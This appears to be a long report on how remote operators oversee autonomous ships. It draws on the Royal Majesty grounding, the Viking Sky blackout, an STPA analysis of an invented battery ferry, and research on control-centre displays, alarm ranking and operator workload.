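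The next officer on watch never saw the second buoy, but told the master he had because the GPS showed the ship on track. Lookouts reported lights they could not have seen from the correct route, and then blue and white water ahead. The officer acknowledged the reports but did nothing. The depth alarm gave no warning because it was still at its harbour setting of zero. At the usual three metres, it might have warned him up to 40 minutes before the grounding.

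The NTSB listed the officers' overreliance on automation first among the causes. It also blamed poor training, the design of the bridge system and the second officer's failure to act on what he had been told. The interaction explains how the ship drifted off course without an effective warning, but ordinary good watchkeeping could still have saved it.

### Why a passive back-up may get no call

In *Design of autonomous maritime systems*, Dittmann and Blanke describe a possible bridge that the officer can leave for a time to do other work, returning when the system calls for attention. They also consider putting that person in a remote control centre. If the *Royal Majesty* had sailed with this kind of passive back-up, the person in reserve would have received no effective alarm for about 33 hours.

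An interaction between subsystems can make the ship unsafe while every measurement stays within its own limit. Most alarms compare one measurement, such as a battery's charge or a motor's temperature, with one limit, so a louder alarm would not solve the general problem.

The ferry with the low battery can be used to put numbers on this. It is travelling at 4 metres per second, or about eight knots. With full thrust astern it slows by 0.2 metres per second every second. Ignoring the resistance of the water, its stopping distance is

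v² / (2a) = 4² / (2 × 0.2) = 40 metres.

The collision-avoidance system adds a margin and plans to start braking 60 metres from an anchored barge. But the power manager has halved the thrust, so the ferry needs 80 metres to stop. After 60 metres of braking, it hits the barge at 2 metres per second. Its speed was normal, its battery was above the alarm limit and its thrusters responded to every command, so no component alarm might sound until the impact.

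The same interaction can make a takeover fail even when an alarm sounds. Suppose the software cannot choose a way round the barge and calls the operator from 280 metres. It calculates that braking must begin within (280 − 40) / 4 = 60 seconds, and the operator needs at most 55 seconds to get ready, so the condition TDL > TMR seems to hold. With half thrust, however, the true deadline is (280 − 80) / 4 = 50 seconds. An operator who takes the full 55 seconds starts braking 60 metres from the barge, too late to avoid hitting it.

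An invisible interaction can make the calculated deadline wrong without making it look uncertain. The IMO's MASS Code calls for attention to events that affect several systems at once, which is one way to look for such errors before a ship enters service.

### Would an active back-up notice?

A person who follows the whole voyage can still overlook a problem that the alarms miss, as the officers of the *Royal Majesty* did. They were on watch throughout, plotted the position every hour and answered the master's questions, so they had the duties of active back-ups, but none of them noticed the change of mode. The NTSB described them as "sailing the map display" because they relied on it instead of on buoys and reports from lookouts.

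*On Your Watch*, a study of the grounding, argues that automation "creates new error pathways" and delays people's opportunities to detect errors and recover from them. Here the delay was more than a day, during which the officers became very familiar with a voyage that was on the wrong track.

Still, being on watch gave them chances that a person waiting for an alarm would have missed. They could see the lights on Nantucket and could have changed the radar from its six-mile range to twelve, which would have shown the island. An operator ashore would have fewer independent clues, because nearly everything on the screens comes through the ship's own sensors and data link. A camera might show white water ahead, but somebody would have to notice it and take it seriously.

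Operators need displays that show whether subsystems agree with each other. On the *Royal Majesty*, a logging machine that took its data from GPS recorded courses of 197 degrees and zero, while the course recorder showed that the ship was steering about 336 degrees. Anyone who compared the two records would have seen that something was wrong with the GPS, but no display showed them side by side.

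ACT's *Autonomous Surface Vehicle Workshop Report* describes automatic checks that follow this principle. They test whether a rudder movement produces the expected change in heading, and whether an increase in thrust produces the expected change in speed. For the ferry, a useful display would show side by side the 80 metres it needs to stop and the 40 metres the collision-avoidance system allows for. An operator who saw both numbers could slow the ferry before any boat came near.

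Showing every relation would be impractical. The nine panels on each MUNIN dashboard can be paired in 9 × 8 / 2 = 36 ways, so an operator with six ships would have 216 comparisons to follow. That is four times the number of coloured flags that the mariners already found hard to follow. Most of the comparisons would be useless, and some interactions involve three subsystems. Designers therefore have to work out in advance which relations matter.

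### STPA on a small ferry

System-Theoretic Process Analysis (STPA), which grew out of Leveson's accident model, is a method for doing this. *Towards safe human–machine interaction in remotely controlled ships* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) sets out the steps, which can be applied to the invented ferry.

The analysts begin with the losses they want to prevent: death or injury, damage to the ferry or another boat, and a crossing that cannot be completed. Then they list the hazards, which are states of the whole ferry that could lead to a loss, such as coming too close to another boat or losing the ability to stop or hold position. They turn each hazard into a constraint, such as "the ferry must always be able to stop before it reaches an obstacle".

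Next, they draw the control structure, a diagram of who or what gives orders and what information comes back.

| Controller | Orders it can give | Information it receives |
|---|---|---|
| Operator ashore | Stop, take manual control, hand control back | Video, position, alarms |
| Collision-avoidance system | Change course or speed | Radar, cameras, position, speed |
| Power manager | Limit thrust, connect or disconnect a battery | Battery charge, speed |

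The drawing shows that the power manager can change how quickly the ferry stops but sends no information to the collision-avoidance system or the operator.

The analysts then take each order and consider four ways in which it could be unsafe.

| | Power manager limits thrust | Collision-avoidance system brakes | Operator takes control |
|---|---|---|---|
| Order missing | The battery runs flat in mid-crossing | The ferry carries on towards a boat | Nobody corrects software that has misread the traffic |
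| Order unsafe in the situation | The ferry loses thrust close to other boats | The ferry stops in front of a ship behind it | The operator interrupts a manoeuvre that was working |
| Wrong time or sequence | The limit begins after the other system has planned its braking | Braking begins at 60 metres when the ferry needs 80 | The operator has too little time left to stop |
| Wrong duration | The limit stays on during an emergency stop | Braking ends while the ferry is still moving | The operator hands control back before the boat has passed |

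The last step is to write causal scenarios. For each unsafe order, the analysts ask why a controller might give it. For example, the collision-avoidance system might brake at 60 metres because its software contains a fixed stopping distance and nobody specified a message to update it. The analysts also ask why a safe order might not take effect. For example, the operator might order full astern 100 metres from the barge, and the command arrives, but the power manager cuts it by half.

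These scenarios lead to four requirements. The power manager must report every thrust limit to the collision-avoidance system, which must recalculate its stopping distance. The operator's screen must show the new distance and the reason for it. The power manager must not disconnect a battery just because the ferry has slowed down.

The company might also want a button that gives the operator full thrust in an emergency. The analysts would have to add that order to the table and examine it too, because full thrust from a weak battery could black out the ferry. Examining new safeguards this way is a practical answer to Perrow's warning about them, but it works only if someone repeats the analysis.

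STPA can also show how the two back-up roles differ. For a passive back-up, the analysts would remove the video and position from the operator's row until an alarm sounds. The missing takeover in the first row of the second table then becomes almost unavoidable when the software misreads traffic, because the operator has no information that would prompt them to act. For an active back-up, the video and position remain, but the analysis shows that the operator still needs to see the thrust limit.

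In failure modes and effects analysis, a method older than STPA, engineers go through a system's parts and ask what happens if each one fails. The NTSB thought this would probably have exposed the *Royal Majesty*'s problem, because an analyst would have asked what followed from a lost antenna signal. The ferry's low battery is harder to find this way because no part fails, so the analysis may have no entry for it. STPA seems most useful for cases like the ferry's, and the *Royal Majesty*'s grounding near Nantucket is a poor reason to abandon the older method.

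### What recent analyses of remote control found

Zhang, Wang and colleagues applied STPA to a ship at the IMO's second degree of autonomy, under remote control with a small crew on board. They identified 10 control actions and 14 kinds of feedback, and five experts helped them identify hazards, unsafe orders and causes. The researchers treat bad feedback as a possible cause of unsafe orders, not as an unsafe order itself, because late or missing information can lead an operator to give the wrong command.

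They combined STPA with the Human Factors Analysis and Classification System, which sorts the causes of human error into four levels. In their hypothetical example, an operator sends a collision-avoidance command too late because too much information and a cluttered display have weakened the operator's situation awareness. Inadequate simulator training and too little attention to workload contribute to this, and those problems stem from a company policy that puts throughput ahead of the design of the control centre. The example shows why an analysis should look beyond the operator's late reaction, since reacting faster would not fix the cluttered display.

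*Safety Analysis of Human Machine Interactions* (Hasbullah and Theotokatos, 2025) divides a remotely operated ship more simply, into an operator, an interface and an autonomous control system that commands the navigation system. It lists four losses, 12 hazards and 16 unsafe control actions. Several resemble the ferry's problems. The interface may pass on an outdated command, the operator may act at the wrong moment because data arrived late, or the interface may prevent the operator from overriding the automation.

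Some of their countermeasures could cause new problems. They propose that the interface should reject operator commands outside an acceptable range, and that operators should confirm critical actions before the system executes them. Both would prevent slips, but an emergency manoeuvre may need an order outside the normal range, and rejecting it would cause the blocked override on their own list. Confirmation also takes time, which matters when the operator has only 20 seconds. The proposals need a second round of STPA before anyone builds them.

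Both analyses give designers a good list of situations to test in a simulator, but they are weaker evidence about what will go wrong at sea. Hasbullah and Theotokatos used only secondary data and acknowledge that this may make their results less accurate and less relevant in practice. Several of their hazards, such as "navigation system failure", are also component failures that older methods already cover.

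### No probabilities, and only the interactions in the model

STPA does not give probabilities. Suppose the ferry has a low battery on one crossing in 100 and needs to brake hard on one crossing in 1,000. If the two are independent, they coincide once in 100,000 crossings, or about once in five years for a ferry that makes 20,000 crossings a year. But heavy traffic might both drain the battery and make hard braking more likely. If the battery is low in one out of every ten hard-braking cases, the two coincide about twice a year. STPA would reveal the scenario in either case, but the company would need operating data to decide how urgent it was.

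Zhang, Wang and colleagues describe an attempt to fill this gap by Ingrid Bouwer Utne and others, who feed STPA results into Bayesian networks to model a ship's risk in real time. The networks still need data, and there is little on accidents that involve autonomous ships.

The results also depend on what the analysts include in their diagram and in how much detail. If they leave out the power manager, they will miss every scenario with a low battery. Zhang, Wang and colleagues describe a ship architecture in which a single control subsystem manages propulsion, steering and power. If analysts drew that subsystem as one box, they would be unlikely to find a conflict between the power manager and the thrusters. Dividing the work among specialists carries a similar risk. Veitch and colleagues cite Leveson's finding that compartmentalising complex operations is often a root cause of accidents.

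More detail makes the analysis longer. Ten control actions with four possible errors each give 40 combinations, before the analysts consider different weather, traffic or modes. They have to stop somewhere, and two competent teams may stop in different places.

A model can also be wrong because a supplier did not share a crucial fact. An STPA team that relied on what STN Atlas knew about the *Royal Majesty* would have modelled the GPS receiver as using Loran-C as its back-up, but the real receiver switched to dead reckoning. At a forum that the NTSB held after the accident, manufacturers worried about keeping integrated bridge systems sound as owners added or replaced components over the years. The NTSB recommended a new failure analysis whenever connected equipment changed. A ferry company that replaces its batteries would need to revisit its STPA, even if the new batteries are better.

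## How do onshore control centres keep operators informed?

STPA can give designers a list of what an operator ashore needs to know, but the control centre still has to get that information off the ship and display it where somebody will notice it. This is hardest for information that never appeared on a screen aboard. *Human Factors Challenges in Future Remote Operations for Electrified Short-Sea Ro-Ro Ferries* (Man and Persson, 2026) draws on field visits and interviews with 44 maritime professionals, mainly in Nordic ferry services. Engineers described noticing faults by an odd sound or smell before any alarm went off. Crews also feel the ship's motion in the swell, and navigators judge angles to other vessels by eye.

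Physical cues can help people notice interactions they cannot see. A captain aboard a ferry with a low battery might feel it braking weakly and look for the reason. An operator ashore would see the speed falling on a screen, and would have to know how fast it should fall to recognise that the braking was weak.

Copying the bridge ashore does not make up for what operators lose by not being aboard. In *Design Principles for Human–Autonomy Interaction in the Maritime Domain*, Saghafian, Park and colleagues (2025) review eight empirical studies, including one from 2018 in which people monitored six cargo ships remotely. The participants used an electronic chart, radar and closed-circuit television that had not been adapted for use ashore. Their situation awareness suffered, they made decisions more slowly and they were more inclined to accept the automation's output. The 2018 study may share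 data with the MUNIN trials that Man and colleagues described in 2015, which also involved six ships, so the two may not be independent evidence against copying the bridge.

### Bandwidth, delay and lost connections

The radio link limits how much of the ship's surroundings an operator can see. Suppose the link can carry a video image 3,840 pixels wide. If the control centre spreads that image over a 225-degree view, each degree gets 17 pixels. A six-metre motorboat, side-on and one kilometre away, takes up about a third of a degree, so it is six pixels long on the screen. If poor coverage forces the system to halve the resolution, the boat shrinks to three pixels.

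A narrower view gives more detail but leaves out what is happening to either side. In their review of 100 studies, Zhang and colleagues describe a test in a Norwegian bridge simulator that compared radar data alone with radar data plus a camera with a limited field of view. With the camera, the operator chose a safer and more cautious manoeuvre, slowing down before turning sharply. The operator also said they could have assessed the situation earlier with a full bridge view. The test is weak evidence for any particular camera angle, but it suggests that the view can change the operator's decision as well as their confidence in it.

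Delay matters most when the operator is steering. Remote pilotage specialists told Man and Persson that a delay of more than about one second may be unacceptable in time-critical manoeuvres. If the picture takes half a second to arrive and the operator's order takes another half second to reach the boat, a motorboat doing 20 knots moves ten metres, not counting the operator's reaction time. Delay also makes it easier to overcorrect, because the operator does not immediately see the effect of the last order.

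A picture that has stopped updating is more dangerous than one that is slightly late. Man and Persson saw a control centre lose its connection during one of their visits. If the screens keep showing the last image, operators may mistake it for a live view of a calm sea. Two ships closing at 24 knots come 370 metres nearer during 30 seconds of frozen video. The display should therefore show the age of every picture and measurement, and change unmistakably when one becomes too old to use. A small time stamp is unlikely to be enough, because the officers of the *Royal Majesty* overlooked small letters on a receiver for more than a day.

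Data of different ages can conflict without the operator realising it. If the camera image is one second old and the radar plot is five seconds old, a motorboat travelling at 20 knots appears in two places about 40 metres apart. An operator, or software that combines the two sources, might count it as two boats.

Porathe expects outages to leave some of the ship's requests for help unanswered, so the automation has to find a solution by itself. The control centre can prepare by showing operators in advance what the ship will do if it loses contact. An operator who knows that a ferry will stop and hold its position can at least ask others to warn nearby traffic.

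### How NTNU designed its Shore Control Lab

The Norwegian University of Science and Technology (NTNU) wanted a control centre designed around the operator's work instead of modelled on a ship's bridge. Veitch and colleagues designed its Shore Control Lab using ISO 9241-210, an international standard for human-centred design. Under the standard, designers first study who will use a system and in what setting. They then specify what users need, produce a design and evaluate it with users, repeating earlier steps where necessary.

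The researchers began with a workshop in which six university staff from fields such as cybernetics, interaction design and sensor fusion identified the centre's stakeholders and their needs. They then visited Bodø in northern Norway to watch air-traffic controllers who run airports remotely. The controllers switched on sound from the airfield to hear the aircraft engines, which persuaded the researchers that sound matters for situation awareness at a distance. The researchers also visited a driverless city bus, where they observed and questioned the "safety host" during normal driving and when the host took manual control.

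The next step was a one-twentieth-scale model of the room, made of fibreboard, plywood, cardboard and foam. The researchers showed it to 13 people whose backgrounds included marine navigation, human factors, AI for cars and control rooms for space missions. A model this crude can't test an alarm, but it lets people discuss lighting, floor space and where the data cables should go while changes are still cheap. The researchers used the comments to develop a more detailed model and then a full-size room with a ship simulator. They planned a later version for real ships.

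The researchers designed the centre for one person, whom they called the "Autonomy Operator". They wanted to establish that one operator could handle one vessel at an acceptable risk before moving on to several vessels and a team. They avoided "captain" and "master" because those words tended to make workshop participants assume the hierarchy of a ship's bridge. The method makes it possible to trace design choices back to observations. But the full-size room was still under construction when they published, so they had not yet measured how well people could work in it.

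NTNU researchers have since built Prometheus, a workstation that restores more of the sensory information an operator loses ashore. Ocean Autonomy Cluster's *Situation awareness by design* describes how Alexey Gusev and colleagues developed it in seven rounds, using operators' comments, usability tests and biometric measurements. The first version was a single screen in a van. The 2025 version is a cockpit with a 225-degree panoramic display, sound that seems to come from the right direction and controls that give feedback through touch. The team tested it on *milliAmpere1*, a small autonomous ferry, and found better situation awareness and lower mental load.

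These results favour putting the view from the vessel at the centre of the workstation, at least when the operator is steering. A company with limited bandwidth would also want to know how much each feature contributes, since a wide video view uses far more data than sound. A panoramic cockpit suits one vessel at a time, so supervising a fleet may require different equipment. Ocean Autonomy Cluster's *Students showcase next-generation shore control solutions at NTNU Shore Control Lab* describes one student prototype that was a screen interface for supervising a fleet and another that was a station for steering a vessel remotely.

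Existing centres often have too many separate displays. Man and Persson visited one with up to 13 screens per workstation, where the navigation, power, alarm, camera and communication systems worked in different ways. Ocean Autonomy Cluster also describes a follow-up project to the NTNU work that aims to bring all ship functions, from navigation to cranes and engine rooms, onto one standard platform. A single platform could make it easier to show how the battery affects braking alongside traffic information, but designers would still need to include it in the display.

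### The traffic picture

A traffic display should show where other vessels are and what the automation has identified them as. Zhang and colleagues describe systems that draw a box around each object in the camera image and mark the same object on a chart. If the box around a motorboat is labelled "buoy", an operator can catch the mistake at a glance before the ship gets close. The operator would then see that the route planner, though working correctly, is using a wrong label from the recognition software.

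The boxes on the video mark only what the software has detected, so an undetected kayak has no box. After an hour of accurate boxes, an operator may look only at the boxed objects. The operator therefore needs a way to see the video without boxes and a reason to look at it.

Some displays colour vessels or sectors of the sea by risk. One scheme in the review uses five colours, from no hazard to extreme danger, based on how close two vessels will come to each other and how soon. Such colours are quick to read, but a simple calculation assumes that both vessels will keep their course and speed, so a motorboat about to turn could stay in the safest colour until it turned. If the display also drew the predicted track, an operator could see this assumption and question it.

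### The next manoeuvre and the reasons for it

An operator who knows what the ship will do next can object before it acts. Researchers call a display transparent if it reveals the automation's plans and reasoning. Koen van de Merwe developed a transparent display for collision avoidance in a doctoral thesis, *Agent Transparency and Human Performance in Supervisory Control*. Van de Merwe first observed and interviewed 11 navigators to find out what information they use. Five navigators then helped shape the display in workshops.

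The main test is in *The Influence of Agent Transparency and Complexity on Situation Awareness, Mental Workload* (van de Merwe, Mallam and colleagues, 2024), where 34 navigators interpreted information from an automated system in 16 traffic situations, some simple and some complex. The display had four levels of transparency, which differed in how much they showed of the system's decisions, planned actions, reasoning and input data.

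More transparency improved situation awareness without adding to mental workload. It was particularly useful in complex traffic, where it cancelled out the loss of comprehension that complexity otherwise caused. But navigators took longer to understand the system's decisions and plans when the display also showed its reasoning. They only had to interpret a display, not take control, so the experiment does not show whether the better understanding would be worth the extra time in an emergency. It probably would be with an hour until the next encounter, but it might not be with the 20 seconds that some participants had in the ferry experiment.

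In *Improving decision transparency in autonomous maritime collision avoidance*, Madsen, Brandsæter and colleagues (2025) obtained less consistent results with nautical students and licensed navigators in a simulator. Their display had layers of labels, diagrams and simulations, and participants preferred the layers that helped them anticipate what would happen. However, the layers did not improve every part of situation awareness, and the researchers noticed a tendency towards passive decisions.

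That tendency suggests that a better display may not keep a back-up active. Saghafian and colleagues attribute it to too much information, but it could also come from operators doubting the software too little, because a neatly drawn manoeuvre with reasons attached is easy to approve. Showing less information would help only with the first problem. For the second, it might work better to ask operators to choose a manoeuvre before they see the software's choice.

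Across the wider literature, Zhang and colleagues find that explanations improve people's understanding more reliably than their trust. This matters less for back-up control, where a display is also useful if it makes an operator rightly distrust a bad plan. Zhang and colleagues also cite a complaint that most guidelines on trust and transparency rest on subjective experience and lack empirical tests.

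### Why this manoeuvre and not another?

Explaining only the difference between two choices can reduce how much operators have to read. In *Why This Avoidance Maneuver?*, Jose, Madsen and colleagues (2026) built such "contrastive" explanations for a widely used type of collision-avoidance planner. The planner simulates many possible manoeuvres and adds up penalties for each one, based on factors such as collision risk, breaches of the traffic rules and departures from the planned course. It proposes the manoeuvre with the lowest total.

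To explain the choice, the software compares the proposal with an alternative, cost by cost. It looks for the largest value of

cost of the alternative − cost of the proposal

and uses that item as the reason. Take a ship that could turn to starboard or slow down. The figures are invented.

| Cost | Turn (proposal) | Slow down (alternative) | Advantage of turning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Collision risk | 10 | 60 | 50 |
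| Departure from planned course and speed | 25 | 15 | −10 |
| Abrupt change of course or speed | 10 | 5 | −5 |
| Total | 45 | 80 | 35 |

The two options differ most in collision risk, so the software uses that to explain its proposal. Since "50" means nothing to a navigator, it converts that figure into the distance at which the vessels would pass. The screen might show that turning leaves 300 metres between them and slowing down leaves 90. It omits the two criteria on which slowing down does better, which keeps the message short but makes the proposal look stronger than it is.

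Any error in the planner also appears in the explanation. On the ferry with the low battery, the explanation could give a 20-metre margin between the planned stop and the barge, because the planner does not account for the reduced thrust. To show how the low battery affects braking, the display would have to add that the margin assumes full thrust, and show the thrust actually available beside it.

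Jose and colleagues tested their explanations with four experienced officers, who watched four videos of encounters and accepted or declined the proposed manoeuvre in each. The officers generally liked the explanations and said they made the planner's reasoning easier to understand. They were less sure that they had enough information to decide, and their answers suggested that the explanations could slow them down. One officer ignored the explanations in a simple encounter because the drawn route was clear enough. Another thought the explanations could save time when several ships were involved.

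In one of the two encounters with several ships, three of the four officers declined the proposal. They wanted to talk to the other vessels and agree on a manoeuvre that would break one of the collision rules. A planner that cannot communicate with other vessels can miss the solution a navigator would prefer, even if it explains its own choice well.

The conditions in this early trial were favourable. The officers could pause and rewind the videos, and the software had the exact positions of the other vessels. Every encounter came with explanations, so the trial could not show whether people decide better with them. Jose and colleagues also warn that some of the enthusiasm may have come from novelty. They suggest letting operators call up explanations when they want them, which fits the evidence so far, including the slower comprehension in van de Merwe's experiment. This approach suits an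 active back-up best, because an operator has to be following the voyage to know when to ask.

### Confidence and limits

A display can also show how far to trust a proposal. Pharmer, Wickens and Clegg (2022), in *When Transparency Fails*, used a simulated collision-avoidance task in which the software's advice sometimes came with a measure of confidence. They based the measure on the actual difficulty of each trial, which they knew as experimenters. A ship's software has to estimate the difficulty, and the confidence it displays may be highest when its assessment of the situation is wrong.

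A single confidence percentage would be of little use for the ferry with the low battery. The software could report 99% confidence that it has identified a barge without detecting that its estimate of the ferry's stopping distance is wrong. Separate figures for the detection, the predicted movement of other vessels and the ferry's ability to carry out the manoeuvre would be more useful. Zhang and colleagues describe a similar display, which uses live bars or a coloured map to show how well the ship can follow its path and avoid collisions despite the noise currently in its data.

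Operators must also be able to tell when the inputs are bad. Saghafian and colleagues review a survey of 69 Swedish pilots who use software to predict a ship's course in narrow waters. The pilots valued the predictions and used them often, but many had taught themselves to use the tool, and they had difficulty detecting sensor errors. A predicted track looks equally smooth whether the data behind it are good or bad, so the display could widen or fade the track as the data get worse.

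For a takeover, the most important limit is the response deadline, TDL. Displaying "50 seconds, at half thrust" is more useful than displaying "50 seconds" alone, because the operator can check the condition the number depends on. If the screen showed "60 seconds, at full thrust" while the battery panel showed a limit, an attentive operator could spot the contradiction.

### Who is in control?

*Towards Efficient Certification of Maritime Remote Operation Centers* sets out four modes of operation from the international technical specification ISO/TS 23860. In strategic control, an operator gives instructions to a whole fleet. In tactical control, the operator influences the short-term decisions of one ship's automation. In direct control, the operator controls the ship's functions personally. In monitoring, the operator observes and evaluates the ship and its surroundings.

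One of these four labels would still not describe some takeovers precisely enough. On the ferry, the operator can be in direct control of the joystick while the power manager sets how much thrust the joystick can command. A better display would list the functions separately.

| Function | In control | Current limit |
|---|---|---|
| Course | Operator | None |
| Speed | Operator | Half thrust, set by the power manager |
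| Holding position if the link fails | Software | Needs two batteries, but only one is connected |

The second row would show why the ferry is braking slowly. The third would show a conflict before anyone needed the fallback. Such a display becomes more important as operators and software share the controls. Andreas Gudahl Tufte, who worked on Prometheus, describes a form of control in which the system steadies and guides the vessel while the operator keeps authority over it. If the vessel does not respond to an order as expected, the operator needs to know whether wind, a fault or the assistance is the cause.

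A change of mode should have its own signal. Man and Persson heard about automated mode switches without any alarm during critical approaches, leaving crews to react afterwards. They also found disagreement about who should have control. Some navigators wanted those on board to keep the authority to manoeuvre, while a fleet engineer thought the control centre should have it from the start. When there are people both on board and on shore, the display should name the person in charge at each end, or each may assume the other is dealing with a problem.

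Porathe suggests that operators take control with a joystick that has a button on top. Pressing the button suspends automatic operation, and moving the stick changes the ship's heading or pushes it forwards, backwards or sideways. Porathe doubts that operators who have lost their ship-handling skill could manage fully manual control. Entering a heading and speed, or dragging a point on the planned route, may be safer for tasks such as avoiding a group of fishing boats. These methods help when the plan is wrong, but they may fail if the control software is faulty because they rely on software to carry out the order.

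### Ranking alarms

On one hybrid ferry that Man and Persson visited, engineers estimated that almost half of all alarms were false, mainly because of faulty battery sensors. On another, a blackout could set off hundreds of alarms at once. An onshore operator responsible for several such ships needs software that puts the urgent alarms first. The software could rank alarms by how serious the consequences might be and how much time is left to respond, and group those that seem to share a cause.

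The blackout of the cruise ship *Viking Sky* off Norway on 23 March 2019 is a good test of any ranking scheme. Porathe reconstructs it from an interim investigation report, a civil protection report and press coverage. Between 5 and 9 a.m., the ship's four diesel generators produced 18 alarms for low lubricating oil. Crew in the engine control room acknowledged each alarm, and each cleared within seconds. The ship sailed on with 1,373 people aboard, towards an exposed stretch of coast where a storm was raising waves of up to 15 metres.

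At 13:37 a generator showed low oil pressure, and at 13:45 two generators shut down. By 13:58 the ship had lost all power and propulsion. It drifted towards the rocks and came within about a ship's length of running aground before the engineers restarted the generators. According to Porathe, the oil was low but had not run out, and it was sloshing about in the heavy seas. The automatic protection shut the engines down to prevent damage, without anyone confirming that it was safe to stop there.

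Sorting alarms by whether they were still active would have put the morning's 18 alarms at the bottom of the list, because they had all cleared. Grouping them would have been more useful, giving operators a single warning of repeated low oil in all four generators, possible automatic shutdown and rough water ahead. That would have shown how the engine protection and the ship's route interacted while there was still time to add oil or change plans.

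Porathe also proposes a button that would let operators delay the shutdown while they watch the oil pressure and cylinder temperatures. With another half hour, the *Viking Sky* would have reached sheltered water. But running an engine without enough oil can wreck it or start a fire, so the button would be safe only if the display also showed how quickly the engine was deteriorating. An operator who had watched the problem develop since morning would be better able to decide whether to delay the shutdown than one who first learned of the problem at 13:45.

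### A screen for the first moments of a takeover

When an alarm alerts an operator, the usual displays may provide all the details but no quick summary of the situation. Porathe has sketched a screen for "quickly getting into the loop". In the example, another ship approaches on the port bow and ought to give way.

| Part of the screen | What the operator can read from it |
|---|---|
| Coloured border and icon | The type and urgency of the event. Orange is a warning that requires no manual action yet |
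| Countdown | The time left before the automation turns the ship to starboard |
| Weather symbols | Wind, current, waves, daylight and visibility |
| The automation's analysis | Which collision rule applies and what the ship will do |
| Alternatives | Other manoeuvres that the operator can choose with a click, with manual control as a last resort |

The countdown also shows the operator what will happen if nobody responds. Porathe insists that the automation should never disengage and hand the ship to an unprepared person. The ship could alert the operator earlier if they are busy elsewhere.

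In the five-minute example given earlier, the waiting operator needed 150 seconds to understand the situation again and had no time to spare. If this screen cut that to 60 seconds, the operator would have 90 seconds to spare. That saving is a guess, because Porathe's concept paper does not test the screen. Researchers could check it in a simulator by calling people away from paperwork and comparing their decisions with and without the screen.

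Porathe also acknowledges that the summary depends on the automation having interpreted the situation correctly. It should work well when the software has identified the traffic correctly but cannot find a safe course. If the software has misclassified a motorboat as a buoy, a clear, confident summary could mislead the operator more than a cluttered one. A short replay of the camera video beside the summary would offer some protection, because the operator could compare the two.

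### A quiet display for a fleet

*Autonomous Technology Makes it Possible to be a Mariner – On Land* (Krogness, 2026) describes a display from the SEAMLESS research project that combines several of these ideas for crews who oversee more than one ship. During normal operation, the crew sees only the most critical information about each vessel. When a ship runs into difficulty, the system alerts the crew and rearranges the screens to give a full overview of that ship, like the one operators already have for *Reach Remote 1*, a 24-metre uncrewed survey vessel. If several ships have problems at once, another crew ashore takes over responsibility.

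There is a good case for this arrangement. If every ship needed the 13 screens that Man and Persson saw at one workstation, six ships would need 78, and nobody could follow them all. Mariners in the MUNIN trials already struggled with 54 coloured flags. Concentrating on one ship in an emergency may also reduce the carryover effect, in which an operator applies knowledge of one ship to another. Man and Persson's interviewees consistently saw this as a risk when people switch between vessels with different routes, traffic and battery levels. Since people watch uneventful screens badly, removing most of the information on them may reduce awareness less than it appears to.

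The first objection to the quiet display is that someone has to decide in advance which information is "critical". The ferry's thrust limit would probably not qualify, since no component has failed, so the screen would look normal until the ferry reached the barge. If an alert did come, the crew would suddenly receive a lot of information about a ship they had barely been following, and would have to work out the situation from there. The crew would therefore be providing passive back-up, even if their job is described as monitoring.

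Handing ships over to a second crew has the same weakness, because the second crew knows even less about the voyage and the first may be too busy to brief them. One centre that Man and Persson visited uses a similar method, in which a back-up operator watches the fleet while a colleague deals with a critical event. Participants thought this arrangement could prove fragile with more ships. Trouble on several ships at once may also have a common cause, such as a storm or a failing data link, which could affect the second crew's own ships too.

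Designers could keep the small display but have it show each ship's next manoeuvre, the age of its data, any automatic limit in force and the tightest safety margin. On the ferry, the actual and planned stopping distances would fit on one line and show a difference that a row of green lights would not. Operators could open the full view of a ship before a difficult passage instead of waiting for an alert.

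Zhang and colleagues propose adapting the display to the operator as well as the ship. Their system would estimate workload from signs such as slow responses and adjust how much it explains and when. It could show less to someone dealing with an emergency and more to someone who has had little to do for an hour. If the estimate were wrong, though, the system might withhold information from an operator who was sitting still because they were concentrating.

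Krogness's article gives the developers' account of how the SEAMLESS display should work. A fair test would compare it with a fuller display by having crews supervise the same ships with each for several hours. Some problems would have to develop without triggering an alert, because a crew could miss those when the display shows only what the system classifies as critical.

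## What work can operators be given so that they stay active?

A display can show an operator what the ship will do next, but the operator still needs a reason to look at it. Whether they have one depends on which tasks they keep, how many ships they look after and who works with them. Porathe (2022), in *Remote Monitoring of Autonomous Ships*, considers poor feedback the cause of out-of-the-loop problems that is easiest to fix through design. A better display helps less when the operator's role is passive. A crew using the quiet SEAMLESS display, for example, would need a task that made them look at a ship before an alert prompted them to.

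The shipping magazine HANSA (2021) warns of both underload and overload, so operators should be able to drop any task meant to fill the quiet hours immediately when an alarm sounds.

| Arrangement | What it should preserve | Main cost | Evidence for ships |
|---|---|---|---|
| Scheduled checks | Knowledge of the voyage | Operator time | Proposed |
| Approving or revising plans | Understanding of what the ship will do | Delay, or approval without thought | Proposed, with indirect laboratory support |
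| Manual manoeuvres | Ship-handling skill | Less attention for other ships | In use on ferries, but without a controlled comparison |
| Graded readiness | Enough warning for the operator's current state | Staff must be as ready as the rota assumes | Proposed |
| Rotation | Attention | More handovers | Proposed |
| Practising failures in a simulator | Skill in rare situations | Time away from the ships | Training facilities exist, but the necessary frequency is unknown |

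### Checks, plans and manual sailing

The MUNIN project planned for each operator to spend ten minutes of every hour "virtually onboard" each ship, checking its key measurements. Six checks fill an hour, so each operator was assigned six ships. Porathe, who worked on the design, now jokingly says five ships would be better, with ten minutes left for coffee. The full centre would have handled about 100 ships from three control rooms, each with six operators and a supervisor.

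A rota of six checks an hour leaves no spare time for an alarm or a phone call. It also leaves each ship unchecked for 50 minutes at a time. If an alarm sounds at a random moment, there is a one in six chance that the operator is already looking at the right ship. Otherwise, the operator last checked that ship 25 minutes earlier, on average. At 12 knots, it has covered five nautical miles since then, and the boats around it have probably changed. Hourly checks should therefore keep an operator informed about the weather, the route and the engines, but they are much less useful for traffic.

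Reviewing plans gives the operator decisions to make before anything goes wrong. The software can wait for approval or go ahead unless the operator objects. Porathe, in *Human-Automation Interaction for Autonomous Ships*, favours the second option, as on the countdown screen described earlier, but then nobody can tell whether a silent operator agrees or is not paying attention. A company could require approval for decisions that can wait, such as a route past a fishing ground an hour ahead, and let the software proceed with urgent ones. The meta-analysis by Onnasch, Wickens and colleagues offers some indirect support for leaving choices to people, but it did not cover ships or long watches.

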